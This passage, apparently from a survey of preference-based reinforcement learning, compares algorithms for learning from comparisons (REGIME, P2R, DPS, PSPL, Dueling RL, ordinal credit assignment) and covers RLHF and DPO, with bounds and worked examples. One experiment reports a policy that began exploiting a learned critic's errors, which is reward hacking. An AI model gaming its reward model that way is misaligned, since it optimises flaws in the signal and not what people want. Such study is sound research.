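In Kong and Yang's method, the agent finishes reward-free exploration before it queries the judge. The judge labels individual state-action pairs as good or bad rather than comparing them. The true reward is 1 for a good pair and 0 for a bad one, and each label is correct with a probability greater than 1/2 + Δ. The agent must also have a set of models, one of which gives the true probability of each label.

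The agent chooses its questions from the pairs it has visited. It scores a pair by how much two models' predictions can differ on it while nearly matching on the pairs already chosen. This score doesn't depend on the judge's answers, so the agent can give the judge all its questions in one batch, unlike in binary insertion.

The number of labels grows as H·D²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, where D measures the complexity of the models. It doesn't depend on ε, because the agent knows the reward exactly once it has estimated the probability of a "good" label accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below 1/2. After that, a more accurate policy requires more exploration but no more labels.

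If a weighted sum of three features determines the probabilities, D is about 3. With five steps and labels that are right at least 80 per cent of the time, the formula gives 500 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. If there are ten states and four actions, and the rewards of the 40 state-action pairs are unrelated, D is about 40 and the formula gives 89,000. In that case, repeating each question takes fewer labels. There are 200 combinations of state, action and step, and by Hoeffding's inequality, taking the majority of 47 labels for each is enough to get them all right with 95 per cent probability, for a total of 9,400 labels. The method is therefore useful mainly when the features let the agent generalise from one state-action pair to another.

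In a simulation with a linear reward, an agent that chose its questions this way needed about 70 labels to find a policy within 0.02 of the best, compared with about 200 for an agent that didn't choose its questions. To find a policy within 0.01 of the best when Δ = 0.05, the agent that chose its questions took about 2,000 environment steps and asked for about 150 labels.

The method could also work with a hidden order. The agent would compare every state it visits with one fixed reference state to find out which states rank above the reference. Giving those states a reward of 1 makes the agent maximise one of the counts N_k, and the choice of reference state determines which one.

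### REGIME

REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, uses comparisons of whole trajectories. It assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d known features and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. It has four stages:

1. The agent explores without a reward and builds a model of the dynamics. It uses this model to predict the average features that each policy would produce. It then repeatedly picks the two policies whose predicted features differ most in directions that the pairs chosen so far don't cover, and runs each chosen pair once to obtain two trajectories.
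2. The judge compares the two trajectories in every pair.
3. The agent finds the weights under which the answers are most probable.
4. It plans the policy with the highest reward under these weights.

Choosing policies is a form of optimal experimental design. Unlike the D-optimal rule described earlier, it leaves out the slope of the logistic curve, which the agent can't know before it has any answers.

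The number of comparisons REGIME needs grows as κ²d²/ε², leaving out some factors, including H⁵ for the horizon H. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) that shows the judge new trajectories throughout exploration. It needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² comparisons, because learning the dynamics takes S²Ad/ε² trajectories and the judge has to look at all of them. REGIME collects as many trajectories but shows the judge only those it needs for learning the reward.

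The saving depends on κ, which measures how flat the logistic curve becomes. Take 100 states, five actions and three features, so that S²Ad = 150,000. If the total reward of a run is at most 1, κ is about 5 and κ²d² is about 230, so the earlier algorithm needs more than 600 times as many comparisons as REGIME. If the total can reach 10, κ is about 22,000 and κ²d² exceeds 4 billion. The 150,000 then makes little difference, and both algorithms need an impractical number of comparisons. Zhan and colleagues show that REGIME, too, can need fewer comparisons if single actions are compared by their long-term value, as described earlier.

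Separating the phases also means that the judge doesn't have to wait while the agent explores, many people can answer at the same time, and the agent can reuse its trajectories when the task changes. Zhan and colleagues point out that OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback, in a similar way, with most of the labelling independent of the later training steps.

The disadvantage of reward-free exploration is that the agent doesn't know which states matter. Suppose one wing of a building contains only states that rank below the entrance hall, where the agent can stay as long as it likes. An agent that compared states as it explored would have no reason to study that wing further after a few comparisons. A reward-free agent will keep measuring the wing's transition probabilities because the next task might depend on them. In small environments, the leading term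 in the number of episodes Kong and Yang require is H times as large as that of UCBVI-BF, a standard algorithm that observes rewards as it explores.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues avoid this extra exploration by letting an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm do the exploring. A Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) supplies the rewards it needs. The interface first runs a random policy to obtain a reference, and it keeps a set of all the reward functions that are consistent with the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm visits a state-action pair and needs its reward, the interface does the following:

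1. If it has already calculated a reward for this pair, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether all the reward functions in the set roughly agree on how much better the pair is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the judge.
3. If they disagree, it asks the judge to compare the pair with the reference many times, converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

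Many standard algorithms can tolerate the small errors in the resulting rewards. In a small environment, they still find an ε-optimal policy if the error in each reward is at most about ε/H. The interface measures every reward relative to the reference, but this doesn't change which policies are best, because it subtracts the same constant from each step's reward and all episodes have the same length.

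Wang and colleagues prove that the agent needs the same number of episodes as the ordinary algorithm would need with true rewards. In a small environment with UCBVI-BF, the number of episodes grows as H³SA/ε² and the number of comparisons as κ²H²S²A²/ε². The number of comparisons doesn't depend on how many episodes the algorithm runs. With ten states and four actions, the interface requests comparisons for at most 40 different state-action pairs, although it repeats each comparison many times.

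In this sense, learning from preferences is no harder than learning from rewards, provided that the agent knows the link function and that the function's slope never falls below some positive number. Wang and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify. An error-free judge violates the slope condition, because the link function is then flat everywhere except at zero.

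The interface also requires more comparisons than necessary because it treats the learning algorithm as a black box. Wang and colleagues modified one algorithm, OMLE, to use comparisons of trajectories directly. The number of comparisons then grows linearly rather than cubically with the complexity of the reward, but it now also depends on the complexity of the dynamics, as in the algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues.

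Wang and colleagues use a different reduction for judges whose preferences fit no utility. If only the final state matters, the agent runs two copies of a learning algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent may change in every episode. After each episode, the judge compares the two final states, and the copy that reached the better one receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. Over time, the two copies approach a von Neumann winner. This works without a link function or known dynamics, so it suits a hidden order over final states. But it doesn't supply the missing gaps, so either the safe or the risky action would count as a winner.

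### Comparing the bounds

In the table below, ε is the permitted loss as a share of the largest possible total reward, which puts the results on the same scale. The entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Episodes | Questions | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF with true rewards | HSA/ε² | None | Nothing |
| P2R with UCBVI-BF | HSA/ε² | κ²S²A²/ε² | Compares state-action pairs |
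| PEPS, fewer comparisons | H²S²A/ε³ + H²S⁴A/ε | H²SA/ε² | Compares continuations from one state |
| PEPS, fewer steps | HS²A/ε² + H²S⁴A/ε | HS²A/ε² | Compares continuations from one state |
| Kong and Yang | H²SA/ε² + H²S²A/ε | HD²/Δ² | Labels state-action pairs good or bad |
| REGIME (without factors of H) | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² | Compares whole trajectories |

For PEPS, S counts the states at all steps together, so an environment with ten possible states at each of five steps has S = 50 in the PEPS rows and S = 10 in the others. With four actions and ε = 0.1, P2R needs 20,000 episodes and about 4 million comparisons. The first version of PEPS needs only 500,000 comparisons, but more than 6 billion episodes. Kong and Yang's method needs 200,000 episodes and, as calculated above, 89,000 labels if the rewards are unrelated and the labels are at least 80 per cent accurate.

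These numbers don't show which method is best in practice, since the bounds may be loose by different amounts and a "good" label gives different information from a comparison. κ also differs between rows. It is about 5 when the judge compares single steps and about 150 for runs of five steps. PEPS has no κ, but its bounds hide a constant for how quickly a policy's chance of winning rises with its value, and this constant can be just as unfavourable.

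### When finding out has a cost

So far, the agent could ask the judge without losing reward. Sometimes it has to give up reward to learn what its actions are worth, for example by going to fetch the judge. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* that a common approach to exploration fails in this case.

In their example, an agent in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby on the left or a large coin further away on the right. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can't learn this unless it pushes the button at some point.

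Many exploration methods rely on optimism, meaning the agent overestimates the value of anything it hasn't tried enough. If the high value is real, the agent benefits, and if not, the observed reward corrects the estimate. In the corridor, an optimistic agent initially believes that both coins are very valuable, so it takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pushed the button, it doesn't see the reward, so its estimate stays high and it takes the same coin in every later episode. It never pushes the button because it expects this only to reduce its total reward.

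Reward-free exploration doesn't have this problem, because the agent can always see which states it has visited. Parisi and colleagues use the same idea but let the agent switch between exploring and collecting reward at every step. They treat the button, or whatever else reveals the rewards, as a second process called the monitor, which has its own states, actions and penalties. At each step t, the agent finds the combination of state and action, including the monitor's, that it has tried least often. If (log t)/N is above a fixed threshold, where N is the number of times the agent has tried this combination, the agent heads for it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

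For every possible target, the agent learns a separate function that estimates how often it will visit that target, with later visits counting for less. It learns these functions by Q-learning with a reward of 1 for reaching the target, much like the artificial rewards in PEPS. The agent always sees this reward, so it can learn to reach the button without knowing what the coins are worth.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent tries every combination infinitely often but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. Its behaviour therefore converges to the optimal policy, but the theorem doesn't give the number of steps this takes. If there are 40 combinations, the agent can reach any of them in at most 20 steps on average, and the threshold is 1, then by their bound the agent spends on average less than 1.2 per cent of its first million steps exploring.

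They tested the method on small grid worlds and similar tasks with a large coin worth 1 and small coins worth 0.1. In some versions the agent had to give up 0.2 to see a reward, which it did by asking, pushing a button or finding the right one of several experts. Their method was the only one to find the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every task and monitor. Pure optimism worked best when all rewards were visible and the dynamics were deterministic, but it settled on worse policies once non-zero rewards were hidden at random half the time.

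The convergence result needs three assumptions about the environment and the monitor:

- The agent can get from any combination of state and action to any other.
- For every reward, there is at least one situation in which the agent can see it.
- The monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing.

The second assumption is necessary because two tasks that differ only in a reward the agent can never see would produce the same observations, even if their optimal policies differ. Similarly, if the monitor could show false rewards, the agent might learn to pursue those instead.

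The first assumption rules out irreversible mistakes. Suppose the agent has to choose between two doors that lock behind it, and the best state is equally likely to be behind either. Whichever door it picks, it has a one in two chance of never reaching that state. If each episode starts again from the same place, the agent can try the other door next time, so it loses only the rest of one episode by choosing wrongly.

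## Can the agent learn the order while already acting well?

Most of the methods above explore first, then act on what they learned. If every episode matters, as when each one is a patient's treatment, the agent has to keep its regret low while it learns. This is harder with comparisons than with numerical rewards.

Suppose the agent runs two episodes in each round and the judge compares them. In the example with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C, taking the safe action twice loses nothing, but both runs end in B, so the agent learns nothing from the comparison. If it takes the safe action once and the risky action once, it loses 0.3 on average, but the judge compares B with A or C. With numerical rewards, even a repeated safe run would show the agent what B is worth. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019)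 describe the general conflict, which is that the agent incurs regret for both runs but learns only from the difference between them.

Low regret also implies that the agent's policies are good on average. If the regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000, a policy picked at random from those rounds loses 0.1 on average. A good final policy doesn't imply low regret, because the agent may have acted badly for 10,000 rounds before finding it.

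### Optimism

An optimistic agent runs only policies that could still be the best. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, describe each trajectory by d known features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of them. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. If the agent knows the dynamics, it repeats four steps:

1. It finds the weights under which the judge's answers so far are most probable.
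2. It discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats, allowing for the uncertainty in the weights.
3. Of the remaining policies, it runs the two whose average features differ most in directions that earlier comparisons have covered poorly.
4. It asks the judge to compare the two trajectories.

Both policies being compared could still be optimal, so neither can be far from optimal once the estimates are good. Choosing the two that differ most makes the comparison informative. If the features describe a whole run, such as whether a robot ever fell over, the best policy may depend on what has already happened in the run.

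With known dynamics, the regret after T rounds grows as κd√T, leaving out logarithms and the limits on the sizes of the features and weights. κ again measures how flat the logistic curve becomes. If the agent also has to learn the dynamics of an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, the bound becomes

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT).

With ten states, four actions, five steps, three features and κ = 150, this is about 1,100√T. The average loss per round falls to 0.5, out of a possible 5, after about 5 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

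Computation is a bigger obstacle. The agent has to search for the two policies that differ most, and even this small environment has about 10³⁰ policies that choose a fixed action for each state and step. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that maximising an exploration bonus of this kind is intractable even in environments with finitely many states.

### Posterior sampling

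Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), the method of Novoseller and colleagues, avoids this search by choosing policies at random according to the agent's beliefs:

1. The agent keeps one probability distribution over the dynamics and another over the utility of each state-action pair.
2. It draws dynamics and utilities from these distributions and computes the policy that would be best if they were correct. It then makes a second, independent draw and computes a second policy.
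3. It runs both policies once, and the judge compares the trajectories.
4. It updates the dynamics from the observed transitions and the utilities from the judge's answer.

The agent automatically explores less as it becomes more certain which action is best. If it thinks the safe and risky actions are equally likely to be best, the two draws give different actions half the time. Once it is 95 per cent sure of the safe action, they differ only 9.5 per cent of the time. The agent then learns less from its comparisons, but it also has less uncertainty to resolve.

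This fails if the judge's answers can't settle the question. If an error-free judge compares only final states, the agent can learn only that u(B) lies between u(A) and u(C). If it considers all values of u(B) between 0 and 1 equally likely, it will take the risky action in half its runs forever and lose an average of 0.125 per run, as calculated earlier.

Novoseller and colleagues rule this case out in their guarantee for DPS by assuming that the probability of a preference rises linearly with the difference in utility. They also assume that a run's utility is the sum of the utilities of its state-action pairs. They prove that, with high probability, the regret grows at most as S√(2AT log A), where T counts individual steps and the regret of a round is the sum of both policies' losses. This is Bayesian regret, averaged over the environments the agent considered possible at the start. The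 result is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit the regret after any particular number of steps.

DPS is easy to compute in small environments because each round needs only two runs of a standard planning algorithm. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on random environments with ten states and five actions, on mountain car and on RiverSwim. In RiverSwim, which has six states, one action quickly leads to a small reward, and the agent must keep choosing the other action to reach a larger reward. DPS clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with a version of posterior sampling that received the numerical rewards. In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did best with the second most reliable judge. According to the researchers, the agent had more difficulty abandoning the small reward when the answers contained almost no noise.

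### Posterior sampling for the final policy

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same loop for a different goal. The agent starts with N stored comparisons and then has K rounds to find a good policy. It is evaluated only on its final policy, not on its losses during those rounds. The method, PSPL, models the judge with two parameters, one for how consistently the judge answers and one for how well the judge knows the true utilities. PSPL forms its initial beliefs from the stored comparisons and finally returns the best policy for the most probable dynamics and utilities.

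Ignoring logarithms and the benefit of the stored data, the bound on the final policy's loss scales as √(S²AH³/K). With ten states, four actions and five steps, bringing the bound down to 0.5 takes K = 200,000 rounds. The bound also shrinks exponentially with N if the judge is an expert. That claim needs caution, because an expert's answers may still not settle which policy is best, as with the safe and risky actions. The formula also has no explicit term for how well the stored runs cover the environment.

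Exact updating is difficult in practice, so Agnihotri and colleagues approximate each draw by randomly leaving out some past answers, adding noise to the initial beliefs and refitting the model. On RiverSwim and mountain car, this version of PSPL had lower regret than DPS and the optimistic method from *Dueling RL*. The optimistic method received none of the stored comparisons, so part of its disadvantage came from having less data. In an image-generation test, PSPL achieved a higher final reward than DPS, while the optimistic method required too much computation to run.

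### Information-directed sampling

The proof for DPS uses a measure of how efficiently an agent explores. The information ratio, which Novoseller and colleagues adapt from work by Russo and Van Roy, is

(expected loss in this round)² / (expected information about which policy is optimal).

If this ratio never exceeds Γ, the total expected loss after N rounds is at most √(Γ·E·N), where E is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about the optimal policy. This is because the agent learns about the optimal policy whenever it expects to lose value, and it can gain at most E of this information in total. When the dynamics are known and the first policy of each pair comes from a fixed distribution, DPS keeps the ratio for the second policy below SA/2.

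Information-directed sampling turns the ratio into a decision rule: the agent chooses its next runs to make the ratio as small as possible. This suits an agent that is learning about its environment and a person's preferences together, because information from transitions and information from answers count in the same unit. Either counts only as far as it helps to identify the best policy. Suppose the agent has three options:

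| Next two runs | Expected loss | Information from transitions | Information from the answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a familiar policy that looks best | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| Try an unfamiliar route | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Compare two very different policies | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The unfamiliar route has the lowest ratio of the three, but the agent can get a lower one by randomising. If it takes that route with probability 1/3 and otherwise repeats the familiar policy, its expected loss is 0.1 and its expected information is 0.067, which gives a ratio of 0.15. The agent then behaves well in most rounds and still learns.

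Information-directed reward learning, described earlier, does not account for what the agent loses while asking questions. But it does not require calculating the information about the optimal policy, which information-directed sampling must approximate in large environments.

### Randomised exploration with fewer questions

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* keeps the random draws but leaves the planning to any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It again assumes a weighted sum of d features and Bradley-Terry answers. In each round, the agent does the following:

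1. It draws weights from a normal distribution that is wider in directions that earlier comparisons have covered poorly.
2. It uses the standard algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for these weights.
3. It runs this policy and the one from the previous round, and the judge compares the two trajectories.
4. It refits its estimate of the weights to all the answers.

The algorithm has two versions, one for each kind of guarantee. To keep regret low, the agent centres the draws on its current estimate, so most of them lead to good policies, and the regret has the bound mentioned earlier, √(κd³T). For pure exploration, it centres the draws on zero, ignoring which policies look good. It may then lose a constant amount in every round, but the loss of its final policy falls as √(κd³/T). With κ = 150, d = 3 and a permitted loss of 0.5, the formula gives about 16,000 rounds. Whether one algorithm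 can achieve both guarantees is an open question.

These bounds cover only the two runs that the judge compares. The standard algorithm may also need many episodes to find each policy, which the bounds leave out.

The judge also has to answer in every round, which is impractical for a person. A second algorithm therefore delays its questions. It collects trajectory pairs until the judge's answers could increase the information by a fixed factor, measured by the determinant of the matrix used in D-optimal design. It then selects the most informative pairs until they contain as much information as the whole batch, and sends them to the judge together. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T, and the regret bound is larger by a constant factor.

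The selection doesn't guarantee fewer comparisons. The paper cites a result by Sekhari and colleagues that in the worst case an agent needs a number of comparisons proportional to T to keep its regret near √T. In a test on a simulated cart and pole, however, the version with selection performed best and used significantly fewer comparisons. The agent planned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural network's policy in small steps. All three versions tested were competitive with PPO trained on the true reward.

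| Method | What the bound limits | How it grows, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| *Dueling RL*, known dynamics | Regret over T rounds | κd√T |
| DPS | Bayesian regret over T steps, in the limit | S√(AT) |
| PSPL | Loss of the final policy after K rounds | √(S²AH³/K) |
| Randomised exploration, low-regret version | Regret over T rounds | √(κd³T) |
| Randomised exploration, pure exploration | Loss of the final policy after T rounds | √(κd³/T) |

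### Judging only the outcome

Some tasks stay hard even when the agent chooses its own runs. One is Ren and Xie's example, originally about stored data, in which a run succeeds only if every step is right. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Each failed run rules out only one, and comparing two failed runs gives a tie, so the agent needs about 524,000 runs on average to succeed. If a judge assessed every step, a single run would reveal the whole combination.

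By contrast, the bounds above for utilities that add up over the states are polynomial in the number of steps, apart from κ.

### Several imperfect judges

Judges who are slightly wrong in a consistent direction impose another limit. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers M sources of feedback, such as annotators or automatic evaluators, that all compare the same two runs. Each source's probability of preferring the first run may differ from an ideal judge's, but these differences add up to at most ω over K episodes.

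In every episode, the agent runs its current policy once and a fixed reference policy once, so the comparison is informative even if the current policy is already good. But the regret doesn't include the reference policy's losses, and it is based on the chance of beating the reference policy rather than on expected utility.

Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to past comparisons about which the agent was uncertain, then chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate. If the agent knows the dynamics, the algorithm's regret grows as √(K/M) + ω. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the larger of these two terms, up to logarithmic factors. If the agent doesn't know the dynamics, the upper bound on regret has additional terms.

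Over 10,000 episodes, 25 sources reduce the first term from 100 to 20. They don't reduce ω, because all the sources may be wrong in the same direction. If ω is 20, the two terms add to 40, while an optimistic method that treats the answers as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, or 2,000. A source that is off by one percentage point in every comparison has ω = 0.01K, so even the best algorithm can keep losing a constant amount per episode.

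### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

The methods so far estimate utilities or rewards and then plan with them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) instead uses the comparisons directly to adjust a policy. The agent starts eight independent runs from the same state. At chosen time points, the judge compares every pair of runs still in progress by what happens from then on. An action's score is the number of comparisons its run wins minus the number it loses, divided by the number of other runs. If a run wins five comparisons, ties one and loses one, the action it took at that point scores 4/7. PPO's update rule then makes actions with positive scores more likely and actions with negative scores less likely.

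All eight runs come from the same policy, so the agent learns only from the variation between them. If they are all equally bad, they tie and provide no information.

The update uses only the order of the outcomes. Yu proves that on average it raises the chance of beating another run of the current policy. In deterministic environments, an optimal policy is stable under this update, while small improvements to a worse policy tend to grow if they lie on that policy's path. In random environments, the update has the same weakness as other rules based on the chance of winning. For example, it favours an action that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise over one that always earns 0.

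A run may also win a comparison because it was already in a better state, rather than because of its next action. To correct for this, Yu trains a critic, a model that estimates each state's value from the same comparisons, and subtracts the result it predicts. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If the critic values one state 1 higher than another, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an average result of 0.46 for the run in the better state. That run's action scores 0.54 if it wins, while the other run's action scores 1.46 if that run wins instead. Subtracting the prediction leaves the average update unchanged if the critic was trained only on earlier data.

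### Which errors matter

The effect of wrong answers depends on where they occur. Yu compared several kinds of error on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with about a quarter of the answers wrong in each case. The final scores were:

| Errors | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Equally likely on every pair | 70 | 259 |
| Mostly on near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Bias towards the run shown first | 250 | 263 |

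If every answer has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, the average signal falls by half but the noise stays the same size. Errors on near ties leave the clear comparisons almost intact. A bias towards the run shown first cancels out on average if the order of presentation doesn't depend on the actions. In this test, the critic prevented the collapse under uniform errors.

### Comparisons against numerical rewards

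Yu tested what the agent loses without numerical returns by comparing the method with GRPO, which scores actions in groups of runs in a similar way but uses those returns. Other agents used PPO with either the true rewards or a reward model learned from the same comparisons. Yu ran each method ten times per task and chose the main tests in advance.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander |
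|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,481 | 1,881 | 262 |
| Comparisons with critic | 2,196 | 2,114 | 258 |
| GRPO with numerical returns | 1,622 | 1,914 | 252 |
| PPO with learned reward model | 2,371 | 1,827 | 205 |
| PPO with true rewards | 4,488 | 1,761 | 235 |

HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots. PPO's LunarLander score with true rewards comes from a longer training run. No task showed a statistically significant difference between plain comparisons and GRPO, but only the LunarLander results were precise enough to show that the two were equivalent to within 10 per cent.

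On HalfCheetah, PPO with true rewards scored three times as high as learning from plain comparisons and twice as high as learning from comparisons with the critic. A lack of numerical returns can't fully explain the gap, because GRPO had them and scored only 1,622. But PPO did much worse with the learned reward model than with the true rewards, even though that model agreed with 99 per cent of the comparisons.

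Relying more heavily on the critic didn't close the gap either. When a learned model alone supplied the action scores, the agent learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse and finished at 798. Its policy had begun to exploit the model's errors about actions, even though the model still compared states as accurately as before.

### Ten per cent of the comparisons

Without a critic, the agent can compare the runs less often and still perform almost as well. Yu found that comparing all pairs every ten steps, and giving the actions in between the same score, preserved 99 per cent of the final performance on HalfCheetah and all of it on LunarLander. Comparing one random pair per run at every step used about 15 per cent of the comparisons but preserved only 81 per cent on HalfCheetah. With the critic, the ten-step schedule preserved only 77 per cent on HalfCheetah, which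 cancelled the critic's advantage.

Eight runs form 28 pairs, so 3 million steps on HalfCheetah provide about 10.5 million possible comparisons. The reduced schedule uses ten per cent of them, which is still about 1 million. A judge who ranked all eight runs at once would need to produce 37,500 rankings.

In most of these experiments, a program generated the answers from the task's own reward. Yu also tried a language model as the judge, on a version of LunarLander in which the craft had to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement the ordinary reward does not include. In the first attempt, every run crashed in every episode because the descriptions given to the judge left out speed and leg contact. With better descriptions, all five runs learned to finish on the left, but they landed in only 27 per cent of episodes, compared with 92 per cent when the answers came from the true objective.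 The judge did little better than chance on pairs of similar crashes, which make up most of the comparisons early in training.

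## What carries over to learning human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of learning from comparisons. When RLHF is used to train a language model, people compare answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), which fitted a reward function to people's choices between short segments of an agent's behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that nearly all later work kept the 2017 paper's assumption that people prefer the segment with the larger total reward.

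### A language model as an agent

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, describe this as a Markov decision process:

| Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|
| Start state | The prompt |
| Action | The next token |
| State | The prompt and all the tokens so far |
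| Trajectory | A complete answer |
| Policy | The model itself |
| Comparison | A choice between two answers to the same prompt |

The hidden order becomes a ranking of all possible answers to a prompt, with a separate ranking for each prompt.

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the agent knows the dynamics exactly, and the dynamics-error term in the earlier bound on lost value is zero. If the estimated reward of every complete answer is within α of the true reward, the policy with the highest estimated value loses at most 2α compared with the best policy.

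The number of states is a new difficulty. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. Bounds that grow with the number of states, like those for PEPS, are useless at this size. The bounds that remain useful depend instead on the complexity of the reward or on how much the possible policies overlap.

A ranking of answers would be enough for a single prompt, since the model could always give the top-ranked answer. A ranking is no longer enough when training limits how far the model can change, or when one model has to answer many prompts.

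### From comparisons to a policy

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* describes the classic training method, which has three steps:

1. A reference model, usually one that has already learned to imitate good answers, writes two answers to each prompt, and a person chooses between them.
2. A reward model r is fitted to these choices under the Bradley-Terry model.
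3. The language model π is trained to maximise the average of r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref the reference model.

The last term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If training could reach any policy, the best one would give each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·e^(r(x, y)/λ).

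Because of the penalty, the sizes of the reward gaps matter even for one prompt. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with equal probability, and λ = 0.5. If their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, the best policy gives A 51 per cent of the time, B 42 per cent and C 7 per cent. If the rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, the order is the same, but the probabilities become 77, 13 and 10 per cent.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the difference in reward between two answers in terms of how much more or less likely each is than under the reference model. DPO then substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and fits the language model directly to the choices.

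In offline training, the quality of the answers in the stored comparisons limits what the model can learn. In online training, the current model keeps writing new answers, and people or another language model compare them.

### Judging a run by its prospects

Knox and colleagues question whether people really judge a segment by the reward collected in it. In one of their example segments, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car avoids an imminent crash and only scrapes the wall. The first car has lost no reward so far, so a judge who adds up rewards would prefer that segment, but most people would probably prefer the one with the scrape.

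They propose that people judge by how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this the segment's regret, which is different from the regret an agent accumulates while learning. With deterministic dynamics, it is

V*(first state) − [rewards in the segment + V*(last state)],

where V* is the value of a state if the agent behaves optimally from then on. Suppose a crash costs 50 and a scrape costs 1. The car that heads for the wall starts with a value of 0, loses nothing during the segment and ends with a value of −50, so its regret is 50. The other car starts with a value of −1, because a scrape is the best it can still achieve. It loses 1 and ends with a value of 0, so its regret is zero.

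When dynamics are random, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the quality of the decisions, not their outcomes. They prove that comparisons based on this regret determine which policies are optimal, even if the judge never errs. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. These segments rank above all others, so the optimal actions are the ones in the top-ranked segments.

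One of their examples resembles the safe and risky actions. The safe action earns 0, and the risky one earns 11 or −10 with equal probability. An error-free judge who compares only rewards ranks the outcomes 11, 0 and −10, and would rank them the same way if the 11 were a 9, even though the safe action would then be better on average. A judge who compares regret prefers both risky runs to the safe one, including the run that lost 10, and so reveals that the risky action is optimal. But this judge must already know which action is optimal, so the information missing from a hidden order comes from the judge's own planning.

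Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking people recruited online to judge the moves of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the model based on total reward, but still poorly. Its test loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people made. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The people had learned the rewards beforehand as amounts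 of money, so the experiment tested how people express a goal they already know.

Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both answers start from the same prompt and end the episode, as they do for a single question and answer. The models can differ for a reply in the middle of a conversation, because a clarifying question may have little value in itself but lead to a better result later.

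### Information the agent can't see

A choice can depend on things that don't appear in the data, such as who made it, which instructions that person was following and even the day of the week. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these things hidden context.

A judge's internal state can have the same effect. Suppose a hint is worth 1 to a student who is confused and −1 to one who isn't. A fixed order exists if the state includes the student's confusion, but the agent sees only the exercise on the screen, so the same hint seems good at some times and bad at others. If the confusion results from earlier exercises, the agent can partly infer it from the history of the session. A language model's state contains the whole conversation, so the model can use anything that left a trace in the text, but not the user's unstated income or mood.

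Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users are from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Including it raises utility by 1.2 on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

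If low-income students gained only 2, the comparisons would be the same, but including the information would be worth −0.4 on average. No method can use the comparisons to tell these cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the order of the answers by average utility.

### What training on pooled answers learns

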